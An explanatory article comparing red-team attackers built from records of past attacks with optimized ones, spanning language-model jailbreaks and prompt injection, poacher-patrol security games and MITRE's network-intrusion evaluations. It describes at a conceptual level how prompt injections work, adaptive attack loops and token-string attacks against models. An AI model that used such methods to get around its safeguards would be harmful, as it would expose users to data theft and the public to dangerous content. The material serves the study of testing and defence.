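# Red Teaming with Records of Past Attackers or with Newly Optimized Ones

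## The two kinds of test attacker

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by attacking it with the consent of whoever runs it. The attackers, called the red team, may be people or programs. Companies have long hired red teams to break into their own networks, and developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use red teaming too. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) cites as an early example the outside experts who tested the company's image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. The company now uses human testers, automated testers and mixtures of the two.

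Most attacks on language models are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey. Often an outsider hides that text in something the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, and in a prompt injection a third party works against the user. Jailbreaks mostly produce content that is dangerous to the public, while a prompt injection harms a particular person, for instance by sending out private data or deleting files.

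A red-team policy is the rule or model that chooses what a red team tries next. Ideally it would reflect the threat distribution, meaning the attacks a deployed system will meet, each weighted by how often people will try it, but nobody can observe that distribution in advance. Imitation builds the policy from records of attacks that people have made. This produces realistic attacks but also reproduces any gaps in the records. Optimization builds the policy through search or training that rewards success against the target system. It finds attacks that work, but there is no assurance that anyone would try them.

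### What each attacker maximizes

Imitation usually takes the form of maximum likelihood. Write π(x) for the probability that the policy chooses attack x, and x₁ to xₙ for the recorded attacks. The tester looks for the policy that maximizes

log π(x₁) + log π(x₂) + … + log π(xₙ)

which is the policy under which the records would have been least surprising. If the attacks fall into a short list of strategies, the answer is the obvious one: each strategy gets its share of the records. If the policy is a language model, training raises the probability of the recorded texts and of other texts that resemble them, so the model can write attacks that nobody wrote before, though of a familiar sort. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, mention an earlier generator that learned from about 50,000 examples that people had written. Their own supervised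 method maximizes the same sum over machine-written questions that had already drawn a harmful reply. That filtering was their choice. The target system appears nowhere in the sum itself, and a recorded attack that failed counts as much as one that worked.

For optimization, let R(x) be the probability that attack x works against the target. The tester maximizes the expected success,

E[R] = the sum over all attacks of π(x) · R(x)

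*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a red-team model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a classifier scores how unwanted the answer is. Training then makes high-scoring prompts more likely. The score doesn't depend on what real attackers do, so a trick that thousands of people use every day scores the same as an equally effective one that no human would think of. Taken literally, a policy would best meet this objective by repeating the single most successful attack, and trained attackers do tend to narrow to one or a few kinds of attack, which researchers call mode collapse.

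### One formula for both

In practice few people optimize without a brake. Perez and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both subtract a penalty for straying from a reference policy. Suppose the reference is the recorded policy, q, which chooses each attack as often as it occurs in the records. The tester then maximizes

E[R] − b · KL(π‖q)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(x)/q(x)) over attacks drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. It is infinite if π gives positive probability to an attack that has zero probability under q. The number b sets the size of the penalty for departing from the records.

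This problem has an exact solution:

π*(x) = q(x) · exp(R(x)/b) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is proportional to recorded frequency times an exponential bonus for success. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which turns it into b · log Z − b · KL(π‖π*). The first part does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes exactly where π equals π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves the result by much this route and points out that the same expression is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, which control theorists and later language-model researchers largely rediscovered for themselves. Readers who prefer calculus will find a derivation of a few lines in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026):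 set the derivative to zero, and log π comes out as log q plus R/b plus a constant.

When b is very large, exp(R/b) is close to 1 for every attack, so the formula gives roughly the same mix of attacks as the records. A very small b makes the bonus for the most successful recorded attack so much larger than the others that nearly every test uses that attack.

In an invented example, attackers have four strategies against a system. The table gives each strategy's share of the records, its chance of success on a single attempt, and its share of the tests at three values of b.

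| Strategy | Share of records | Success per attempt | Tests at b = 1 | Tests at b = 0.1 | Tests at b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% | 57% | 11% | about 0% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 29% | 7% | about 0% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 14% | 82% | about 100% |
| D | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected success over all tests | 6.7% | | 8.1% | 33% | 40% |

If a tester draws attacks from the records, 6.7% of them will succeed (0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%). At b = 0.1, the weights are 0.6 × e^0.2 = 0.73 for A, 0.3 × e^0.5 = 0.49 for B, and 0.1 × e^4 = 5.46 for C. C therefore makes up 5.46/6.69, or about 82%, of the tests.

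D works nine times in ten but is never tested. Its bonus at b = 0.1 is e^9, roughly 8,100, but the formula multiplies that by D's recorded frequency of zero, so its weight is zero for any b. If one record in a thousand had been D instead of A, D's weight would be 8.1 and it would get 55% of the tests. For a tester who optimizes from records, whether an attack was recorded at all matters more than any other difference in the table.

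It matters because attackers change methods. If half of them switch to D and the rest carry on as before, the true success rate becomes half of 6.7% plus half of 90%, or about 48%. The imitating tester expected 6.7%, and the tester who set b to 0.1 saw 33%. Coverage, the share of the threat distribution that belongs to attack types the test included, drops from 100% to 50% for both testers, although neither changed their test. A tester who searched with no tie to the records would have put every test on D and reported 90%, with zero coverage before the switch and 50% after it.

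Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so a probability of exactly zero is an idealization. But training can reward only what the model produces. If D had a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples would include it about 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after training that rewarded correct solutions to mathematics and other problems with checkable answers. In six comparisons with a thousand or more attempts per problem, the problems that only the trained model solved made up at most 2% of its successes. One trained model gained 48 problems and lost 175 that its predecessor could solve. Solving problems differs from attacking a system, and the gains were not zero, but they are consistent with the formula, by which this kind of training mostly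 makes existing successes more frequent. The formula doesn't explain the losses, since the exact solution would keep every recorded success within reach; *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to a small b in a model that cannot represent the ideal policy.

Published attack models also often depart from the formula by using a general-purpose language model, rather than a model of recorded attacks, as the reference policy. Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, and relied on the penalty to keep the prompts from turning into gibberish. With such a reference, a large b makes the attacker write ordinary prose. Hong and colleagues report that raising b made the prompts more varied but considerably less effective, as one would expect when the reference is bad at attacking.

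### Three questions a test can answer

The figures 6.7%, 40% and 90% are all correct for the same invented system, but they measure different things. Problems arise when someone uses one of them to answer a question that requires another.

The rate at which today's attackers succeed is an average over the threat distribution, and the natural way to estimate it is from a fair sample of real attacks. Anyone who has to predict next month's incidents, or decide how many staff should handle them, needs this rate. Optimization gives a poor estimate of it because the search is designed to pick attacks out of proportion to their use. Even with D out of reach, the tester at b = 0.1 reports a rate five times too high for today's attackers.

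Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluators of a defence should try to find the worst attack, following the convention in computer security that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They distinguish attackers by access: some can inspect the model's internal parameters, some see only the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, and some see only the finished text. How often an attack occurs is irrelevant to this search. The strongest attack found sets only a lower bound on the worst case, because a longer search may find a stronger one.

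A developer who wants to repair a system needs to know how many kinds of attack work, because a patch against D leaves C succeeding 40% of the time. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) define automatic red teaming in these terms, as finding the set of prompts whose responses cross a fixed threshold of harm. They want all prompts above the threshold to count alike, so that one scoring 0.83 is worth about as much as one scoring 0.96. They object to simply maximizing the harm score because it confines the attacker to a small part of that set. OpenAI similarly reports that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that do not work. Any count of the kinds of attack also depends on where the tester draws the line between them, which the data do not determine.

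### Attack types that nobody has recorded

An imitating tester can at least estimate how much the records are missing. Biologists have long faced the same problem. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, describes how the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya in the early 1940s, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would bring. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, found a simple estimate for a closely related quantity, the probability that the next specimen belongs to a species not yet seen. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of records. If 1,000 recorded attacks include 30 types that occur only once, the estimated probability that the next attack is of a new type is 30/1,000, or 3%.

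If we set aside one of the 1,000 records at random, the chance that it was the only example of its type is 30 in 1,000, and in that case the other 999 contain nothing like it. The estimate assumes that the next attack will be of a new type about as often as the record set aside. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give a limit on the estimate's systematic error, and for 1,000 records that limit is about 0.2 percentage points. Random variation can cause a larger error, because the count of 30 could easily have been 25 or 35.

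This 3% is a share of attacks, not the number of missing types. Eriksson distinguishes it from two quantities that are harder to estimate: the number of new types that a further sample of a given size would contain and the total number that exist. Without some assumption about how rare the rarest types are, nobody can forecast new discoveries far beyond the size of the current sample, and how far they can forecast grows only with the logarithm of that size. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) cautions against treating a lull in discoveries as proof that no new types remain. Even with exactly 100 equally common types, 300 records would miss about five on average.

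Software testers also use this method. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds generated inputs to other software to expose flaws. When a fuzzing run finds no errors, a tester can use the Good–Turing estimate to put an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one, a use that *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also describes. This addresses an old objection that a run that finds nothing supports no conclusion, however long it lasts. However, the limit applies only to inputs from that fuzzer. A red team that runs the same calculation on its own attacks learns how likely its own policy is to turn up something new, but nothing about outsiders who choose their attacks differently.

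The estimate also rests on the assumption that every record is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Attackers violate both halves of it. One person posts a jailbreak and hundreds copy it, so that 500 records may amount to a single event. Eriksson meets the same difficulty with butterflies, which cluster, and treats days of trapping as independent instead of specimens; a tester could likewise count sources instead of messages. Nothing comparable helps when the distribution itself changes. Take 1,000 records from the invented system, 600 of A, 300 of B and 100 of C. No type occurs exactly once, so the estimate of unseen attacks is 0%. Then half of the attackers switch to D, and the true figure is 50%. The old records contained no trace of the switch for any estimator to pick up, and attackers have every reason to make one once a defender has fixed what the records contain.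 (Records also hold only the attacks that somebody noticed and kept.)

Böhme did find that the estimates have some tolerance for a milder kind of change. The fuzzer in his trials, AFL, adjusts its inputs based on what it has already found, which also breaks the assumption. Over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates still became more accurate as inputs accumulated. But AFL adapts to explore, not to counter a defender, and nobody repaired the programs while it ran.

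### Repeated tries and attackers who adapt

All the success rates so far are rates per attempt. The term "attack success rate" can also mean the share of scenarios in which an attack works, where a scenario is one task with one harmful goal and the attacker may try many times. The two can differ enormously. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

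1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 100, this comes to 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An attacker who repeats Strategy A, the weakest in the table, 100 times will usually break the system at least once.

The same arithmetic limits what a test with no successful attacks can show. Wu and colleagues give the standard bound, which is that after n independent attempts without a success, one can be 95% confident that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 failed attempts the bound is about 3%. If the true rate were at that bound, 95% of attackers who made another hundred attempts would succeed. After 8,192 failures the bound is about 0.037%, which is reassuring if the attacker is a person typing each message, but much less so if the attacker uses a script that can send 10,000 messages.

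This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose the 2% arises because the attack always works in two scenarios out of a hundred and never in the other 98. Repeating the attack then doesn't help, and the rate per scenario stays at 2% after any number of tries. The invented system falls between these extremes. With ten attempts each, half the attackers succeed at least once if they draw a strategy from the recorded mix before each attempt, but only a third do if each keeps to one strategy. The rate per attempt is 6.7% in both cases, so a tester who reports only that rate leaves out how much repeated attempts help the attacker.

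Real attackers often learn from refusals. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the target behaves, whereas a static attack set is a fixed list that the tester replays unchanged against every system. Nasr and colleagues criticize much research on jailbreaks and prompt injection for relying on static lists of attacks that worked against some earlier model when they were published. A developer can lower the measured success rate by training a model on the list or filtering for it, whether or not the system has become harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues recommend an adaptive loop in which the attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores them against the target, selects the most promising and updates the method for the next round. Either a person or a training algorithm can run the loop. Where it works, the chance p that an attempt succeeds rises from one attempt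 to the next, so the formula for repeated tries with the initial p underestimates the chance that at least one succeeds.

An attacker can be static or adaptive whether it is built by imitation or by optimization. If a tester optimizes attacks against one model and then replays them against its successor, the replayed attacks are static, however they were found. A policy trained on records of whole conversations may have learned how people rephrase a request after a refusal, so that it both imitates and adapts.

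People still use static sets largely because they take little computation and effort to run, and because testing systems on the same list makes them easy to compare. An adaptive attack must start over for each new version of the target. Nasr and colleagues report that one well-known automated method, which adjusts a string of only 20 tokens (word fragments) at the end of a prompt, takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the target at each step, or 256,000 queries in all.

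## Patrols against poachers

Park rangers face a choice much like the red team's. They can patrol only a small part of a park each day, and they can plan those patrols either for poachers who behave like those in their records or for the most damaging poacher possible. Researchers have compared the two kinds of plan in experiments with hundreds of people and have tried the first kind in real parks.

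Most of this work uses a Stackelberg security game. A defender with a limited number of guards first commits to a schedule that guards each target with a certain probability. Papers on security games call this probability "coverage", but "patrol probability" avoids confusion with test coverage. The attacker learns the probabilities by watching, but not where the guards will be on a particular day, and then picks one target. If the target is unguarded, the attacker earns a reward and the defender suffers a loss; otherwise, the attacker incurs a penalty. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, list systems that agencies have built on such games, including schedules for dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, fare inspections on the city's metro and Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour.

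The defender uses the attacker model to choose a patrol schedule rather than to test one, so an error in the model sends rangers to the wrong places instead of producing a misleading success rate. As in red teaming, the model can be fitted to past attacks or calculated as the attacker's best reply to each schedule the defender might adopt. A very cautious defender can instead choose the maximin schedule, which has the least bad worst outcome whatever the attacker wants and requires no knowledge of the attacker.

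### Predicting the attacker or limiting the damage

A perfectly rational attacker works out the expected value of each target, (1 − x) · R + x · P, where x is the patrol probability, R the reward and P the penalty (a negative number), and picks the highest. People do this only roughly. In an older model, quantal response, they attack every target with some probability, and more often the higher its expected value. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced expected value with a simpler score. They called the result SUQR, for subjective utility quantal response:

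score = w₁ · x + w₂ · R + w₃ · P

probability of attacking a target = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all targets

Nguyen and colleagues fitted the three weights to people's past choices by maximum likelihood, so SUQR is imitation, even though it has the same exponential form as the formula that combines imitation and optimization. They obtained weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from 33 people who played ten games with rewards and penalties of up to 10 points. SUQR adds a probability to a reward, whereas a rational attacker would multiply them, but they suggest that people may decide by simple rules of thumb.

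With these weights, SUQR gives the following predictions for an invented park with three targets.

| Target | Patrol probability | Reward | Penalty | Expected value | SUQR score | Predicted share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterhole | 50% | 8 | −4 | 2.0 | −2.57 | 14% |
| Valley | 30% | 5 | −3 | 2.6 | −1.56 | 39% |
| Ridge | 20% | 2 | −1 | 1.4 | −1.38 | 47% |

The waterhole's score, for example, is −9.85 × 0.5 + 0.37 × 8 + 0.15 × (−4) = −2.57. Its exponential is 0.077, and the exponentials of all three scores add up to 0.540, so the waterhole's predicted share of attackers is 14%. A perfectly rational attacker would always go to the valley, but SUQR predicts that almost half of attackers will go to the ridge, which has the lowest expected value and the fewest patrols. The fitted attackers avoid guards more than they would if they maximized expected value. Ten extra percentage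 points of patrol probability cut the exponential of a target's score by about 63%, and offsetting that would take 2.7 extra points of reward. The defender then looks for the schedule with the best average result against choices predicted this way.

*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) limits the harm from attackers' mistakes instead of predicting them. Its method, MATCH, starts from the attacker's best choice. If the attacker does something else, the defender's extra loss may be at most β times what the attacker gives up, so a small mistake can do only a small amount of harm. In the invented park, an attacker who goes to the ridge instead of the valley gives up 2.6 − 1.4 = 1.2 points. With β = 1, a schedule is acceptable only if an attack on the ridge leaves the defender at most 1.2 points worse off than an attack on the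 valley. MATCH requires the payoffs but no records of past attacks.

### Experiments with people

In the first contest, on more than 100 sets of payoffs, MATCH beat a method that relied on ordinary quantal response, even after Pita and colleagues had used plenty of data to re-estimate that model's one parameter. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the model had the wrong form. On 100 sets of payoffs that they had not used for fitting, people's choices were statistically compatible with ordinary quantal response in only 8% of cases, and with SUQR in 51%.

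Nguyen and colleagues then tested the schedules in an online game modelled on the terminals of Los Angeles airport, in which players choose which of eight targets to attack while three guards protect them. The players were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who earned a bonus for successful attacks. The same people played against both schedules. The researchers picked 22 sets of payoffs from 1,000 because the competing methods produced clearly different schedules for them, and at least 45 people played each game. They repeated the comparison with 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, and then with online workers in a larger game. In all, 547 people played 11,102 games. The table shows the number of sets of payoffs on which each schedule did significantly better for the defender.

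| Attackers | Game | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 targets, 3 guards | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 targets, 3 guards | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, old weights | 24 targets, 9 guards | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, new weights | 24 targets, 9 guards | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were closer to perfect rationality than the online workers, but not close enough to justify planning for it. A schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker did worse against the experts than the SUQR schedule on all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly worse on 19. However, SUQR's lead over MATCH was smaller against the experts than against the online workers, and its weights still came from the online workers. The lead also shrank when Nguyen and colleagues used the old weights in the larger game, and recovered once they refitted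 the weights to 388 choices from that game. A learned model evidently works best on the people and the game it was fitted to.

MATCH also improved when Nguyen and colleagues tuned β and measured the attacker's mistakes with the SUQR score instead of expected value. SUQR was only slightly ahead of this version, doing significantly better on five sets of payoffs and worse on three. But both improvements use the learned model, so the result supports combining records with caution more than doing without records.

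### Attackers who learn from one round to the next

Poachers return, and they remember what happened last time. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had online players place snares for hippopotamuses in a park of 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger, in five rounds over several weeks. The first patrol schedule was always maximin because there were no records yet. After each round, the researchers refitted their models, and the same people played against the new schedule. On average, 38 people completed all five rounds for each model.

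In the second round, all but one of the learned models did significantly worse than keeping the maximin schedule. On one map of the animals, the defender scored −5.26 points with a version of SUQR and −0.18 with maximin. On another map, the same version did better than maximin from the third round on, but it needed all five rounds to make up its early losses, and the other existing models never made up theirs. In a real park, a round may last months, and the early losses would be animals killed by poachers.

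One cause was that people adapted. About 75% of those whose snare succeeded chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% of those whose snare failed. The existing models accounted for where people had attacked but not for whether the attack had succeeded.

The other cause was that the first-round records contained reactions to only one schedule. Plain SUQR, fitted to those records, gave patrols a positive weight, as if rangers attracted poachers, although players had avoided the most heavily guarded cells. Kar and colleagues prove that under such a model the defender's best schedule puts the rangers in the same places every day, which leaves all the other cells permanently open. They corrected this in all the learned models in the contest by letting the models distort probabilities, since players seemed to underrate low and medium risks and overrate high ones. SHARP, the only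 learned model that did not fall behind in the second round, also adjusts the attractiveness of targets according to earlier successes and failures at similar targets. It applies a quarter of this adjustment after the first of five rounds and all of it only after the fourth. In the second round, SHARP scored −0.10 points on the map where the SUQR version scored −5.26, and narrowly beat maximin. A variant that applied the full adjustment from the start did worse.

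*Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) explains in general terms why accurate predictions can lead to a poor schedule. A model can score well by predicting attacks accurately under the schedules that dominate its data and still be badly wrong about the one that the defender now wants to adopt. A thousand attacks against one schedule do little to fix this. Data from a variety of schedules helps, though the defender may not need many. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes a proof that, for a family of models that includes SUQR, a defender can find a nearly optimal schedule after observing responses to only three. The proof requires many attacks against each of the three, and attackers who do not adapt.

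When records are scarce, it also matters which errors the model makes. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of three targets worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the attacker, all equally important to a defender with one guard. The best schedule splits the guard evenly between the first two. A defender who wrongly believes the values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 still chooses this schedule, but one who slightly overrates the third target does not. Perrault and colleagues therefore trained a model to maximize the defender's expected result rather than predict attacks as accurately as possible, and tested it on the records from the 2013 experiments. When they varied the number of recorded attacks per game, its largest gain over the usual method was 28% in games with eight targets and 66% in games with 24, the latter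 with a single attack per game. When they instead varied the number of games in the training data, the gain with eight targets reached 33% at 20 games but disappeared with fewer than ten. The model's predictions were 2–20% worse by the standard measure. The test used no new players, only attackers reconstructed from the old records under SUQR's own assumptions, so the gains depend on SUQR being roughly right.

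### Real records and field tests

The online players could see every patrol probability and the researchers could see every attack, but neither is true in a park. Sinha and colleagues used 655 attacks that rangers recorded in 2012 in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, which they divided into 2,423 cells of one square kilometre. They had to estimate the patrol probabilities from the rangers' routes. A flexible model, which assumed little more than that poachers respond smoothly to changes in patrols, predicted these attacks better than SUQR, with an error of 2.15 against 2.9 on a logarithmic scale. SUQR did better on a small set of data from online players. They attributed this to the small sample and to real poachers perhaps behaving in more complicated ways than people playing a game.

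The records also depend on where rangers looked. SUQR assumes that rangers notice every sign of poaching, so an area they seldom visit looks safe. *CAPTURE* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by estimating, for each cell, the probability that poachers attack it and the probability that rangers detect an attack if one occurs. The model allows for poachers who return to old sites and does not require the number of poachers as an input. It predicted the rangers' findings better than earlier models when fitted to 12 years of records from the same park.

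Predicting what rangers will find is easier than predicting where poachers will strike. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017) found that CAPTURE sometimes rated 80% of the park as almost certain to be attacked, which is useless for planning a patrol. They compared 41 models over two years of data. The best was a combination of decision trees, which sort cells by a series of questions about features such as terrain and distance to roads. It scored 3.5 times as high as CAPTURE. This model still imitates past attackers, since it learns from records of attacks, but it works without a theory of how people weigh risk, which had helped so much in the online games.

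Rangers then used this model in the park for a month. They made ten times as many findings as the historical average, including a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares that had not yet been set. A one-month comparison with a historical average is weak evidence, because the season or the rangers' enthusiasm could explain part of the difference. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes later tests that are more convincing. Rangers found poaching in 38 cells of Murchison Falls, another Ugandan park, and removed more than 1,000 snares in a month from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They put comparable effort into searching areas of Srepok that the model rated as low-risk and found no poaching there. The same project also added some caution to the learned model by accounting for the uncertainty of each prediction when planning patrols, which raised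 the detection of poaching by an average of 30%. None of these field tests compared the model with a worst-case schedule, so the direct evidence on how the two compare still comes from the online games.

Patrols also change what the next set of records contains. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) uses more than 230,000 GPS readings to reconstruct patrols in the two Ugandan parks from 2010 to 2016. More patrolling in an area reduced later poaching there, but poachers also moved to areas nearby. A model fitted to last year's records may therefore describe a pattern that last year's patrols have already changed.

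### Attackers who fake their preferences

If poachers know that rangers learn from their behaviour, they can act in ways that mislead the rangers. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies an attacker who consistently acts as someone with different preferences would, so that the defender learns the wrong ones. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 point if an attack on either target succeeds, but the attacker gains 3 points from A and only 1 from B. Neither side loses anything if an attack fails.

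If the defender knows these values, the best schedule guards A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. Both targets are then worth 0.75 to the attacker, who by the usual convention breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks A. The defender loses 0.25 on average. Suppose instead that the attacker behaves throughout the learning period as if A, too, were worth only 1 point. The defender learns to split the guard evenly, and the attacker keeps up the pretence and attacks A. This doubles the attacker's true average gain to 1.5 and the defender's average loss to 0.5. The defender cannot detect the deception from the records, because an attacker who really had those preferences would have produced the same ones.

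The even split is the maximin schedule, and Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind an attacker can always do best by steering the defender to maximin. The defender then learns a schedule that it could have calculated with no data.

Their main remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a rule that turns what it learns into a schedule and makes lying unprofitable. In the example, the defender could guard B 49% of the time whenever the data suggest that the attacker values A and B equally. An attacker who pretends to have those values must then attack B to keep up the pretense, and earns about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would earn by being honest. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best such rule when the defender can list the possible types of attacker. When it cannot, they suggest using small changes in the schedule to steer the attacker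 at random among equally attractive targets. An honest attacker is indifferent among these targets, but a deceiver can no longer count on getting the one it wanted.

In simulated games with randomly generated types of attacker, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. The losses became large once the list of types included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other attacker would like to imitate that type. In those games, the best rule sometimes recovered nearly all of what the defender had lost to deception.

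There is also a practical objection, which is that the attacker loses by pretending while the defender is still learning. Gan and colleagues leave out this loss because they assume the learning period is short compared with the time in which the deception benefits the attacker. Suppose the defender guards A 60% of the time and B 40% during the learning period. Attacking A is then worth 1.2 to the attacker and attacking B only 0.6, but the pretence requires attacking B. A single organized gang that expects to work in the same park for years might accept that loss. Among many independent poachers, each would bear the loss individually while all the others shared the benefit, so few would have a reason to try.

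### When the learned models do better

The learned models beat the worst-case ones when their records came from similar attackers in a similar game and showed how those attackers reacted to several schedules. They did better because people's mistakes are predictable, and a schedule built for a perfect attacker wastes guards on attacks that people, even intelligence officers, seldom make. When the records covered only one schedule, maximin was safer. Rangers in a new park could reasonably start with maximin, vary their patrols on purpose, and rely on a fitted model only gradually, as SHARP does.

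Poaching suits this approach better than most security problems. De Nittis and Trovò note that poachers are numerous, attack often and do little surveillance first, so they leave plenty of records and plan each attack less carefully. An airport may go for years without an attack and then face someone who has prepared for months. That leaves few past attackers to imitate, and a single wrong prediction could do more harm than years of better schedules had prevented.

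Unrecorded attacks are also much less of a problem in security games, because the map lists every target in advance. SUQR gives each target some probability of attack, even if nobody has ever attacked it, so gaps in the records can distort the estimate for a place but cannot reduce it to zero. But the map lists only places, so if poachers switched from snares to a method that rangers do not know to look for, the worst-case schedules would work no better against it than the learned ones.

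## Tests of company networks

A company's network has no complete list of targets. An intruder might get in with an employee's password, through a software flaw or through a supplier, and from there many routes lead to important files and accounts. Testers can copy the routes that known hacking groups have taken, or use a program to search for routes.

### Replaying a known group's attack

Security professionals call the copying method adversary emulation. Analysts read intelligence reports about a group's past intrusions and break the intrusions down into steps. Testers then write a plan with the same steps and run it against a test network or, with permission, a live one. This is a narrow form of imitation, because the red-team policy follows the plan line by line and has almost no choices to make.

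Many plans draw on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit, introduced in 2015. It is organized by tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as getting in, avoiding detection or stealing data. Each tactic is divided into techniques, the means attackers have used to achieve it. Since 2019 MITRE has also used the catalogue to evaluate products that watch a company's computers for signs of an intruder. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), the team picks real attackers whose techniques are in ATT&CK, runs a simulated attack with Caldera, MITRE's software for automating emulation, and records what each product detects and how often it raises a false alarm. The result is a detection rate rather than an attack success rate, so a product can score well even if the network's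 defences against intrusion are weak.

The 2025 round emulated two groups, the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda and the criminal group Scattered Spider. MITRE describes Scattered Spider as known for tricking employees, evading multi-factor authentication and moving fast through cloud services. The Scattered Spider scenario used a network that combined a company's own machines with rented cloud servers, and it was the first time MITRE had tested products against attacks inside cloud infrastructure. It included deceiving staff, abusing their login identities, exploiting the cloud servers and misusing legitimate tools already on the machines. *Game of clones* (Thompson and McIntyre, 2025), which gives the perspective of Sophos, a participant, explains that such an attack runs as one chain from the first access, through keeping a foothold and spreading to other machines, to the final damage.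 Sophos and its competitor CrowdStrike both reported detecting 100% of the attacks in the round.

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that the aim is to measure how well a product detects one particular attacker, and that results from different years should not be compared. A perfect score therefore means that the product would probably detect Scattered Spider if the group behaved as it had before. The score is much weaker evidence of how well the product would detect a group with other methods, or Scattered Spider after it has changed its own.

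### When vendors know the script

MITRE's plan is a static attack set, and vendors know in advance which group it will copy. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) compares the evaluation to an open-book exam in which participants can also adjust their products during the test. In 2024 MITRE added a lot of harmless background activity to make the test more realistic. Some vendors then set their products to raise alarms at all kinds of harmless events, which caught the attack but would have overwhelmed a real security team with false alarms. After that round, Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that vendors who claim 100% are probably using unrealistic settings, publishing only flattering results or treating the test as a competition, according to SecurityWeek.

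Techzine gives an average detection rate of 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023, when about 30 vendors took part. In 2024 two-thirds of the 19 participants detected less than half of the attack, and in 2025 the average among the remaining 11 was almost 100%. This rise does not show that the products had improved, because the weaker participants had left and each round copied different attackers. The 2025 attacks may have been ones the remaining products were better at detecting.

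Three large vendors also stayed out of the evaluations in 2025. Microsoft said in June that it wanted to put all its resources into its own security initiative and new products. In September SentinelOne (2025) likewise gave priority to its product and engineering work. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said it was shifting its engineering and testing resources, and pointed out that it had detected every technique in the previous two rounds. That record left it little to gain from another round. CrowdStrike did take part, but Igal Gofman, a director of engineering there, called the evaluations "vendor theater". He still saw value in tests based on attackers' known techniques.

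Clancy agreed that taking part takes a lot of vendors' staff time. He also conceded that MITRE, which tries to make each round harder than the last, may have gone too far in 2025. He acknowledged that an annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had lapsed, and promised to revive it for 2026. MITRE defended the programme as independent testing based on real attackers' behaviour, and promised more dialogue with vendors, consistency and adaptation to new threats.

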